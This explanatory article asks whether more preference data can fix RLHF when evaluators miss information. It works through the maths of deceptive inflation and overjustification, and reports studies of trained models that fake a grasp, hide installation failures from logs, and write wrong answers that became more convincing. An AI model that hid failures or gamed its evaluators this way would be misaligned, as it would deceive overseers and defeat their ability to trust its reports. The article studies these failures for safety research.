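# Can more data fix RLHF when human evaluators lack information?

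## RLHF and what its evaluators may not know

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it for goals that people can recognize more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or a clean backflip. People compare samples of the system's behavior, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to behave in ways that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, described RLHF as the central way of fine-tuning the leading language models.

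RLHF trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. If these evaluators approve of an answer because they missed its error, training rewards the error. A natural response is to collect more comparisons, more careful ones, or examples chosen to correct the fault. Whether this can work depends on why the evaluators went wrong, particularly whether they lacked a fact that more comparisons would not supply.

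An evaluator may be a person or a model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how pre-trained models can supply the preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Like a person, a model evaluator can lack facts.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard RLHF recipe goes back to a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. The recipe has three steps, which developers repeat or run side by side.

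1. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a rule for choosing actions or answers, produces some behavior. An evaluator looks at two samples and records which is better. This record is a preference label. In the 2017 experiments the samples were video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors read a description of the task of one or two sentences and then took three to five seconds over the average pair. They could also call two clips equal, or say that they could not compare them.
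2. A reward model, which is a neural network that outputs a score, learns from the labels until its scores predict the evaluators' choices.
3. The policy learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. With language models, developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because without one the policy often ends up producing nonsense that happens to score well.

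The reward model saves human labor. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1 percent of the policy's interactions with its environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that an evaluator taught the policy to backflip with about 900 judgments, made in under an hour, while the policy had about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the backflip by hand, but the resulting flip was less elegant.

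Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how choices relate to value. Call $G(a)$ the true return of an episode $a$: how good the episode is by the evaluator's own values, given all the facts. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which the chance of preferring one episode to another is the sigmoid of the difference in their returns:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(G(a) - G(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(a) - G(b))}}$$

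If two episodes have equal returns, the evaluator is equally likely to choose either. If the returns differ by 1, the evaluator has a 73 percent chance of choosing the better episode, and if they differ by 3, the chance is 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess's Elo ratings, which estimate the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings. In training, the reward model's total score for an episode replaces $G$, and the fitting procedure adjusts the network so that the formula gives high probability to the choices evaluators actually made. The formula depends only on the difference between returns, so adding the same constant to every return would not change its predictions.

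Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later alternative, skips the separate reward model. It keeps the preference labels and the Bradley–Terry formula, but takes the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ from the policy itself:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training pushes the score of each preferred answer above the score of the rejected one. DPO thus removes a training stage and the trial-and-error loop. The labels are still the only evidence about which answer is better, so DPO does not correct mistakes in them.

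Both methods assume that the evaluator's choices follow $G$, but computing $G$ requires knowing all the facts. An evaluator has only a judged return, $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is how good the episode looks given what the evaluator observes and believes. $G_{\text{obs}}$ can diverge from $G$ for quite different reasons.

### What an evaluator can lack

The best-known case comes from the 2017 project, in which researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball while evaluators watched through a single camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping. Casper and colleagues explain that the labels failed to stop this because the evaluators saw a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene and could not tell a real grasp from an apparent one. This is called partial observability, which means that the evaluator sees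 only part of what happened. OpenAI's remedy was to draw thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, rather than to collect more labels of the same picture.

An evaluator can also see the whole response and still fail to foresee its consequences. Suppose a traveler asks a chatbot to plan a journey and immediately rates the plan highly. Two weeks later, the traveler misses the second flight because forty minutes was not enough to change terminals. A closer reading might have caught this, but often the relevant fact does not exist yet when the evaluator gives the rating. For this reason, some researchers have tried collecting judgments after the outcome is known.

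Evaluators may also lack the time or skill to judge an output, even when they can see all of it and its quality doesn't depend on future events. For example, someone who reads no Japanese can't tell which of two Japanese translations of a letter is better. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also cite work in which people overlooked security holes that coding assistants had introduced.

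These conditions need different fixes. A second camera would have exposed the robot hand, but it would not help the reader who doesn't know Japanese. The conditions also overlap in practice. An evaluator who has the full record of an episode but only ten minutes to read it will skip most of it, which is why Casper and colleagues say that limits on time, attention or care can amount to partial observability.

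### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The benefit of more data depends on the kind of mistake in the labels. Random errors favor no particular answer, so with enough labels they have almost no effect. Christiano and colleagues included such errors in their model by assuming a 10 percent chance that an evaluator answers at random, reasoning that people keep making some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. If an attentive evaluator would pick clip $a$ with probability $p$, the labels will favor $a$ with probability $0.9p + 0.05$. This probability is above one half whenever $p$ is, and anyone who knows the error rate can solve for $p$.

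Systematic errors push comparisons in the same direction each time. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always recognizes an action of type A as worth 1. The evaluator recognizes an action of type B as worth 10 in 40 percent of cases, but overlooks its value and rates it 0 in the other 60 percent. Comparisons will favor A about 60 percent of the time, although B is worth more on average. After 100 comparisons, the share favoring A will typically be within about five percentage points of 60 percent, and after 10,000, within about half a point. The additional labels make the wrong ranking look more certain but don't correct it.

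Part of the problem in that example is that a comparison records which action won but not by how much. If the evaluator gave numerical scores instead, B would average 4 and rank above A. But this works only if the evaluator recognizes B's value often enough. If the evaluator recognized it in only 5 percent of cases, B's average score would be 0.5, still below A's.

Ignorance can even produce labels that look random. For example, evaluators who know that the camera cannot show depth might toss a coin whenever they compare a grasping hand with a hovering one. As they label more comparisons, their labels approach an even split, and the reward model wrongly learns that the two behaviors are equally good. The policy can then end up with whichever behavior is easier.

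The Bradley–Terry formula allows for random noise around the right answer but not for a consistent bias away from it. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of training, adopts the formula without any information about the evaluator's systematic bias, and acknowledges that this could lead to poor inferences about what the evaluator wants.

### Is this a data problem?

Some researchers treat outer alignment, the part of alignment that concerns giving a model the right training signal, largely as a question of data quality and quantity. The signal is right if the training data correctly favor aligned behavior over misaligned behavior, and wrong if mistakes in the data let a misaligned policy score better than an aligned one. What developers should work on now therefore depends on how many labels they will need and how good each one has to be. Experts can check every label in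 a small dataset. A large one needs hiring, instructions and quality control, and even a sound scheme for supervising difficult work could fail if the people carrying it out are careless. Proposals such as debate, in which models argue before a judge, have the same problem because they also train a model on somebody's verdicts.

The same 2017 experiments provide good evidence for this view. DeepMind (2017) reported that the method was open to reward hacking, which means gaming the score, if human feedback stopped early in training. The policy kept exploring and reached situations on which nobody had given feedback, where the reward model overestimated the reward. In one recording of a ball game, the policy kept hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning or losing a point. An evaluator watching that clip could easily see what was wrong. Labeling the new behavior is the obvious fix,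 and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training prevents the policy from exploiting weaknesses of the reward model.

Labels can also be far better than those three-to-five-second judgments. WebGPT was an OpenAI model that answered questions with citations from the web. The contractors who compared its answers had passed a trial and worked from a 17-page manual. They spent about ten minutes on each comparison and had the citations to help them.

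Critics reply that calling alignment a data problem leaves too much out. Perfect labels for every situation would be enough, but nobody can obtain them, so a solution has to work with labels that people can produce. It also has to give some reason to expect good behavior in situations the labels do not cover. Those who favor the data framing largely concede this last point and treat robustness in new situations as a separate problem.

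Another objection is that labels cannot contain information the labeler never had. If two episodes look identical to an evaluator but one is much worse, no number of that evaluator's labels will reveal which. Theorists have proved that even learning from unlimited preference data can converge on the wrong target.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they can mean different things by "better data". The white lines in the robot's scene produced better labels by giving evaluators more information. It is fair to call the robot hand a data problem that OpenAI solved if "better data" includes labels from better-informed evaluators, but not if it means only more labels from the same camera. The two sides still disagree about how often developers can get the missing facts, and at what cost.

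Casper and colleagues draw a related distinction between tractable problems, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental problems, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF to overcome. They list 13 tractable and 10 fundamental problems, and say that the boundary between the two is not sharp.

| Part of the process | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Finding representative evaluators; evaluators' harmful biases; deliberate poisoning of the data; simple mistakes; partial observability; biased data collection | Tasks too difficult for people to judge; evaluators open to being misled; cost against quality; richness of feedback against efficiency |
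| Reward model | Evaluating the reward model | Capturing one person's values; capturing a diverse society's values; wrong generalization from correct labels; reward hacking |
| Policy | Effective optimization; exploitation by adversaries; biases from pretraining; loss of variety in outputs | Failure in deployment despite correct rewards; power-seeking |
| Reward model and policy together | Shifts in the data as both change; balancing efficiency against overfitting | None listed |

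"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classes partial observability as a tractable problem because developers can give evaluators all the information in the policy's observations, although presenting it in a form people can follow may be challenging. This remedy doesn't involve collecting more labels. It also leaves out consequences that haven't happened yet, since the policy hasn't observed them.

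They consider the two problems listed next to it fundamental. People cannot properly judge superhuman performance on complex tasks, because human intelligence is limited. Human fallibility also cannot be fully removed, especially while training pushes the policy toward whatever wins approval. Giving an evaluator the complete record of a long, technical piece of work may therefore replace a tractable problem with a fundamental one.

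That exchange matters more as the work gets longer. The contractors in 2017 saw an entire two-second clip. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days for an expert, although the models usually finish several times faster. An evaluator with a few minutes has to judge such work from the end product, a summary or some excerpts. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's next round of results, published in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant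 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), included added tasks that would take people far longer still.

METR's 16-hour warning concerns software tasks that a program can score, where an automatic test can often replace the evaluator. Human judgment matters most where no test exists. Newsroom America, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people, so replacing the evaluator with a model may not help much with such work yet.

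## What preference learning converges to as data grow

As evaluators supply more labels, random errors average out and the reward model approaches a limit. Theorists find this limit by assuming that evaluators compare every pair of episodes so often that the share of choices going each way equals its true probability. They then ask which return functions fit those probabilities. If only one fits, ignoring differences that could not change the policy, the return function is identifiable. If several fit and they favor different policies, more labels of the same kind cannot determine which is right.

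### Evaluators who see everything

The sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry formula always rises, so each probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, and a learner can run the formula backwards:

$$G(a) - G(b) = \ln\frac{P(a \succ b)}{1 - P(a \succ b)}$$

A learner that compares every episode with the same reference episode can recover the difference between each return and the reference's, but not the reference's return itself. A wrong guess about the reference's return shifts every estimated return by the same constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons of complete episodes determine the return up to such a constant.

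The constant does not affect training. The true value of a policy $\pi$, written $J(\pi)$, is the average true return of the episodes it produces. Adding 5 to every return adds 5 to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. The comparisons also do not determine how an episode's return is divided among its steps. For example, a reward function could add a point at the halfway mark and subtract it one step later without changing any total. But the totals are enough to rank policies. So if evaluators saw everything and chose as the formula assumes, enough labels would identify the best policy.

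The recovery works only because evaluators make mistakes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, and a policy must choose between a certain 9 and an even chance of 10 or 0. The certain 9 is better, but if the middle outcome were worth only 1, the gamble would be better, even though the outcomes would keep the same order. An evaluator who always picked the better outcome would give the same labels in both cases. An evaluator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks 9 over 10 about 27 percent of the time but almost never picks 1 over 10, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the outcomes are. Skalse and colleagues point out that error-free comparisons therefore carry less information than noisy ones, and not always enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

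The mistakes therefore have to follow the formula exactly. Suppose that evaluators answer at random in 10 percent of comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the learner does not account for this. The learner then estimates a true difference of 3 as 2.3 and a true difference of 1 as 0.9. More labels do not remove this distortion. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to fit the assumed model perfectly, and they leave the effects of a misfit to future work. Random answers like these keep the order of any two episodes correct, but the order can reverse if evaluators are wrong about what happened.

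### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, changed one assumption in this setup. Their evaluator sees only an observation $O(a)$ of the episode $a$, such as a camera image or a log file, and several episodes can produce the same observation. The evaluator still cares about what really happened and knows how good each possible episode would be, but does not know which episode produced the observation.

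The evaluator therefore forms a belief. Let $B(c \mid o)$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to episode $c$ after seeing observation $o$. The judged return is the average of the true returns of all the episodes that might have occurred, weighted by this belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(a) = \sum_c B\big(c \mid O(a)\big)\, G(c)$$

The evaluator then chooses between two episodes by the Bradley–Terry formula, with judged returns in place of true returns. Developers who run standard RLHF on these labels fit a return function $\hat{G}$ as if the evaluator had seen the episodes themselves. With unlimited labels, the fitted probabilities match the real ones:

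$$\sigma\big(\hat{G}(a) - \hat{G}(b)\big) = \sigma\big(G_{\text{obs}}(a) - G_{\text{obs}}(b)\big)$$

Inverting the sigmoid on both sides and rearranging gives

$$\hat{G}(a) = G_{\text{obs}}(a) + \big[\hat{G}(b) - G_{\text{obs}}(b)\big]$$

If the reference episode $b$ stays fixed, the bracket is a constant, so the reward model learns the judged return $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. The same argument showed that it learns the true return $G$ when evaluators see everything. The next stage of training optimizes the policy for the highest judged value, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average judged return of its episodes. More labels bring the reward model closer to $G_{\text{obs}}$, but closer to $G$ only where the two agree.

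A small example shows how far apart they can be. An agent carries out a task on a computer, and the evaluator reads only the log. To the evaluator, a success is worth 1, a failure that the agent reports is worth −1, and a failure that it hides is worth −2. Successes and hidden failures leave the same clean log. The evaluator believes that 90 percent of clean logs come from successes and 10 percent from hidden failures, and so judges every clean log at

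$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.7$$

The evaluator compares a hidden failure with a reported error. The hidden failure's clean log looks better by 1.7, so the evaluator prefers it in 85 percent of comparisons. An evaluator who knew the facts would rate the hidden failure worse by 1 and prefer it in 27 percent of comparisons.

The standard error, which measures how far the observed share typically falls from the true probability, is 0.036 after 100 labels on this pair and 0.0036 after 10,000. But the share settles around 85 percent, so the reward model's estimate converges to a reward 1.7 higher for hiding an error than for reporting it. Comparisons between a success and a hidden failure split evenly because the evaluator sees two identical logs, whereas an informed evaluator would choose the success 95 percent of the time.

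The evaluator in this example could be careful, since one clean log in ten may really have hidden a failure when the labeling began. Moderately more suspicion would not help. An evaluator who believes that a share $h$ of clean logs hide failures values a clean log at $1 - 3h$. This value falls below −1 only when $h$ exceeds two-thirds, so training favors hiding failures up to that point.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

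A policy can gain judged value at the expense of true value in two ways. To define them, Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error about an episode into an overestimation error $E^+$ and an underestimation error $E^-$:

$$E^+(a) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(a) - G(a)\big), \qquad E^-(a) = \max\big(0,\; G(a) - G_{\text{obs}}(a)\big)$$

A bar over either symbol stands for its average over all the episodes a policy produces. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its judged value are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower.

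Hiding errors from the log is deceptive inflation. Neither definition refers to intentions, so a policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without any plan to mislead. Training only has to reward behavior that leaves the evaluator with false beliefs.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because informing an evaluator is normally good. It becomes a fault when informing the evaluator does more harm to the task than the information is worth. Lang and colleagues describe a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could report on the past week in 15 minutes, but goes into so much detail that no time remains to plan the next week. The student's work suffers even though the adviser knows more about it. The name comes from psychology, where the overjustification effect describes people coming to depend on outside rewards to keep working at a task.

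The theorem compares a policy $\pi^*$, which has the highest possible true value but not the highest judged value, with a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, which has the highest judged value but not the highest true value. It assumes that a given episode always produces the same observation. Under these conditions, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, a policy that standard RLHF would select, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

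The proof is short. For any single episode, at most one of the two errors is above zero, and $E^+ - E^-$ always equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises the judged value and lowers the true value, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up too, so average overestimation must rise or average underestimation must fall. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation, since the judged value has also risen, and a fall in underestimation is overjustification, since the true value has also fallen.

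By the same equation, the size of the shift (the rise in overestimation plus the fall in underestimation) equals the judged value gained plus the true value lost. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the theorem in these terms, as the condition that an inferior policy can look best only if the evaluation error shifts far enough in its favor to offset its lower return.

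Much of this argument also holds for policies that are not optimal in either sense, because the equation applies to any policy and the later steps require only that judged value rise and true value fall. So if evaluators like a model more after another month of training, but it has become worse by their own values, they came to overestimate it more or underestimate it less over that month. However, the theorem does not imply that RLHF will go wrong. If an evaluator overestimated every episode by the same amount, the ranking of policies would stay the same.

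Checking whether evaluators overrate a trained policy is a poor test of whether training went wrong. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a policy chooses among four actions. The evaluator can't tell A from B, or C from D. A is the best action, C is a little worse, D is worse than C, and B is disastrous. D also carries a small risk of turning into B. RLHF selects C rather than A because A looks identical to B. The evaluator underrates C because it might have been D, so the check would find no overrating even though the policy chose a worse action than A.

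A policy can also be rewarded for hiding or revealing things it did not cause. In another of their examples, chance decides whether an episode begins in a good or a bad state. A policy can score better by skipping a valuable step that would reveal a bad start, or by taking a harmful step that reveals a very good one.

### Two software installations

Lang and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. In the first, the agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip. It can then stop, install CUDA (Nvidia's software for running general computations on its chips) with normal logging, or install CUDA with an added instruction that discards error messages. Counting from when the drivers are in place, stopping is worth 0, a successful CUDA installation is worth 10, and a logged failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth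 $-5 - r$, where $r$ measures how much the evaluator minds the concealment.

A hidden failure leaves no trace of CUDA in the log, and neither does stopping. Let $h$ now be the evaluator's belief that such a silence conceals a failure. The evaluator judges silence at $-h(5 + r)$ and a logged failure at −5. A success looks the same whether or not the agent would have discarded errors. Discarding them therefore looks better than logging them whenever

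$$h < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

The threshold is five-sixths when $r = 1$, so an evaluator who is 80 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure still rewards the agent for hiding failures. The threshold drops to one quarter when $r = 15$.

Above the threshold, whether RLHF selects the best policy depends on the chance $p$ that the installation succeeds. If $p$ is more than one-third, the best policy is to install with normal logging, and RLHF selects it. If $p$ is less than one-third, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, but RLHF never selects it, whatever the evaluator believes. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while an attempt with errors discarded leaves either the same silent log or a visible success, so the attempt always looks better. RLHF therefore gives a trusting evaluator an agent that hides its failures, and a suspicious one an agent that logs fully but makes attempts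 not worth making, because a logged failure looks better to that evaluator than a silent log.

In the second task, by contrast, a silent log can hide a success. The agent has installed Python and can either stop or try to add NumPy, a numerical library. By default the installer logs only errors, so a success looks the same as stopping. A "verbose" setting makes successes visible but produces a long log that the evaluator dislikes. Relative to stopping, a success with the default setting is worth 5, a success with the verbose setting $5 - r$ and a failure −1.

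Let $t$ be the evaluator's trust that silence means a success. The evaluator judges silence at $5t$. Verbose attempts hide nothing, so the evaluator judges them at their true average value, $p(5 - r) - (1 - p)$. RLHF selects stopping if silence looks better than this, and verbose logging if it looks worse. The behavior switches at

$$t = \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the threshold is 0.3. RLHF does not select the quiet installation on either side of this threshold, even when that is the best policy. A quiet attempt risks a visible error, and if it succeeds, it gets only the score the agent was certain to get by stopping.

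The table gives results for four settings with $r = 1$. Values count from the point where the agent has installed the first package.

| Setting | Best policy (true value, judged value) | Policy RLHF selects (true value, judged value) | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, $p = 0.5$, $h = 0.5$ | Install with normal logging (2.5, 2.5) | Install with errors discarded (2.0, 3.5) | Deceptive inflation |
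| CUDA, $p = 0.1$, $h = 0.9$ | Stop (0, −5.4) | Install with normal logging (−3.5, −3.5) | Overjustification |
| NumPy, $p = 0.5$, $t = 0.9$ | Install quietly (2.0, 1.75) | Stop (0, 4.5) | Both |
| NumPy, $p = 0.5$, $t = 0.1$ | Install quietly (2.0, −0.25) | Install with verbose logging (1.5, 1.5) | Overjustification |

In the third row, the agent does nothing and the evaluator credits it with a probable success. This is mainly deceptive inflation, since overestimation rises from 0 to 4.5. But the policy meets both definitions, because underestimation also falls, from 0.25 for the quiet installation to 0.

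Lang and colleagues checked the two thresholds by simulation. They trained a reward model on the exact choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator, which is equivalent to having unlimited labels, and then computed the best policy for the learned scores. In the CUDA task, the behavior switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy task, it did so in all but four settings, where the policy chose verbose logging although the formula predicted stopping. The mismatch may arise because their reward model added up scores for individual states, whereas the derivation allows any score for a whole episode. The simulations confirm the algebra in two deliberately small environments, but they cannot show how often evaluators of real systems hold beliefs on the wrong side of a threshold.

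### Why direct preference optimization inherits the problem

DPO has no separate reward model, but it fits the same labels with the same formula. Return to the agent with the clean logs, and suppose that a task has failed and the policy must now write either a clean log or an error report. With enough labels, DPO sets the difference between the scores of the two answers to 1.7. Because each score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio between the trained policy and the starting model, this fixes the odds of hiding the failure:

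$$\frac{\pi(\text{hide})}{\pi(\text{report})} = e^{1.7/\beta}\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{hide})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{report})}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of hiding by about 5.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, which lets the policy move further from the starting model, it multiplies them by about 24 million. With labels from an informed evaluator, the value would have been $-1$ instead of $1.7$, and training would have made hiding rarer. A larger $\beta$ makes the increase in hiding smaller, but no choice of $\beta$ turns it into a decrease.

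Lang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a theorem about inverse preference learning, a broader method that includes DPO. This method converges to the optimal policy for the return function that best fits the labels. When the labels come from partial observations, that return function is $G_{\text{obs}}$, and deceptive inflation and overjustification follow as before.

### How much depends on the assumptions

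Real people do not choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, and they rarely compute the expected value of everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues regard the formula as an optimistic assumption and expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. The exact thresholds depend on the formula, but another of their examples shows that the underlying failure does not. A policy can choose A, B or C, and the evaluator cannot tell outcome B from outcome C. Choosing C is best, even though it occasionally produces A instead. However the evaluator chooses between observations, the labels cannot separate outcomes B and C, so the two receive the same score. If that score is higher than A's, choosing B scores best because it never produces A, and if it is lower, choosing A scores best, so no labeling rule makes C the only top-scoring choice.

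The result also holds for evaluators who try to compensate. Even if an evaluator knew exactly how RLHF works and labeled strategically, C would still not rank above the alternatives.

The assumption that each episode always produces the same observation matters more. Suppose that a hidden failure leaves a clean log only half the time, and otherwise leaves traces that let the evaluator judge it correctly at −2. Its average judged return is then −0.65, which is 0.35 above that of a reported error. But the evaluator sees only one log at a time, and prefers the hidden failure to the reported error 85 percent of the time when the log is clean and 27 percent when it contains traces. The average is 56 percent, which the learner converts into a score difference of 0.23 instead of 0.35. The reward model still ranks hiding above reporting, but its scores no longer equal the judged return, so the proof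 that RLHF maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ fails. The relation between judged value, true value and the two errors still holds when observations are random.

The model also assumes that the evaluator has a belief about every possible episode. In a complex environment, people can only form beliefs about a few features that matter to them, such as whether a program runs. Lang and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also exclude systems that describe their own results to the evaluator, such as an assistant that manages someone's savings and reports that they are growing. Such a system could influence the evaluator's beliefs directly.

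Finally, the evaluator's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. A learning algorithm given this belief could sometimes correct for it, but standard RLHF does not. The judged and true values of a policy are equal in one special case, when the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced each episode, knows how the environment works, and reasons perfectly from both. Such an evaluator may still be wrong about single episodes, but the errors cancel over all the policy's episodes, so $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$.

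To value policies correctly, an evaluator would have to score the same clean log differently depending on the policy that produced it. Suppose the agent fails at 40 percent of its tasks. A policy that reports every failure has a true value of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and a policy that hides every failure has a true value of $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. An evaluator who knows that the agent follows the first policy can trust every clean log and score it 1. An evaluator who knows that the agent follows the second scores every clean log −0.2. Averaged over each policy's episodes, these scores give the correct values, and the honest policy ranks higher. A reward model trained on fixed judgments, however, gives the same clean log one score under both policies.

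The gap remains even if the evaluator learns how the current policy behaves. Suppose the agent hides every failure and the evaluator finds out, so the evaluator now values a clean log at −0.2 and a reported error still at −1. When comparing the two, the evaluator prefers the clean log 69 percent of the time, and training continues to favor hiding. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to judge whole policies, which Lang and colleagues say requires unrealistic knowledge. An evaluator with that knowledge could work out a policy's average return without looking at any episodes.

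## Evidence that trained models exploit what evaluators miss

The theorems describe the policy that training would reach with unlimited labels and perfect optimization. Real training stops short of that, so a model might never find the answers that fool people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people to judge language models before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew the right answer.

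### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The first task was reading comprehension of passages about 5,000 tokens long (somewhat under 4,000 words). For each question, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test, an automatic check of its output on a given input. Each problem had 34 tests on average. Llama-2-7B answered the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote the programs. Both are small models, with about 7 billion parameters each.

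For question answering, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate training runs. The "task-specific" one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the "general" one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated an evaluator with a rule. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. The rule makes no random errors, so the programming experiment isolates systematic error.

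Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, had ten minutes for each, and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew which version of the model had produced an output.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
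|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

A false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator approves. Wen and colleagues counted these only on problems both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which problems the model could solve does not explain the increase. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators did worse than chance at judging the model trained with the task-specific reward.

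The evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained, using the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540). But the model's outputs had changed. Before training, it sometimes defended one answer and ended up arguing for the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its layout was so clear that evaluators easily found the mistake.

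Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct reward, which checked the chosen answer against the key or ran all the unit tests. On 160 of the original 250 problems for each task, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than under the flawed rewards. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning produces misleading outputs regardless of the reward. The comparison is less informative for the reading task, because the correct reward ignored the argument. Training therefore did not reward persuasiveness, and evaluators often marked the arguments "unsure". A reward that scored arguments accurately might have had a different effect.

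The evaluators in this study lacked time more than information. They had the passage, but a typical adult would need about a quarter of an hour to read it. They could run the programs, but they could not think of every test. The two software installations in the previous section involved a different problem, because evaluators could not find an error that the agent had discarded from the log, however long they looked. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so it is unclear how much another ten minutes would have reduced the effect.

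### A critique and a failed replication

Training on the reading task did involve a hidden fact. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models scored each argument without seeing the story it was about. The policy saw only the beginning of the story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. Because the policy usually could not know the answer and the reward model could not check it, the policy had little to learn except how to sound right.

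Wen and colleagues told their critics that these flaws were part of the design, since people who evaluate long documents also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen and colleagues' paper presents its setup as standard RLHF and never mentions these restrictions. A table in that paper's appendix does leave the story out of the reward models' inputs. But it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

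Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model. In the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. The policy also learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original study it had stayed close to 50.

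When the story was withheld again, accuracy stayed near chance even with the new model and new prompts, so most of the improvement depended on the story. This is strong evidence that information matters more than the amount of data.

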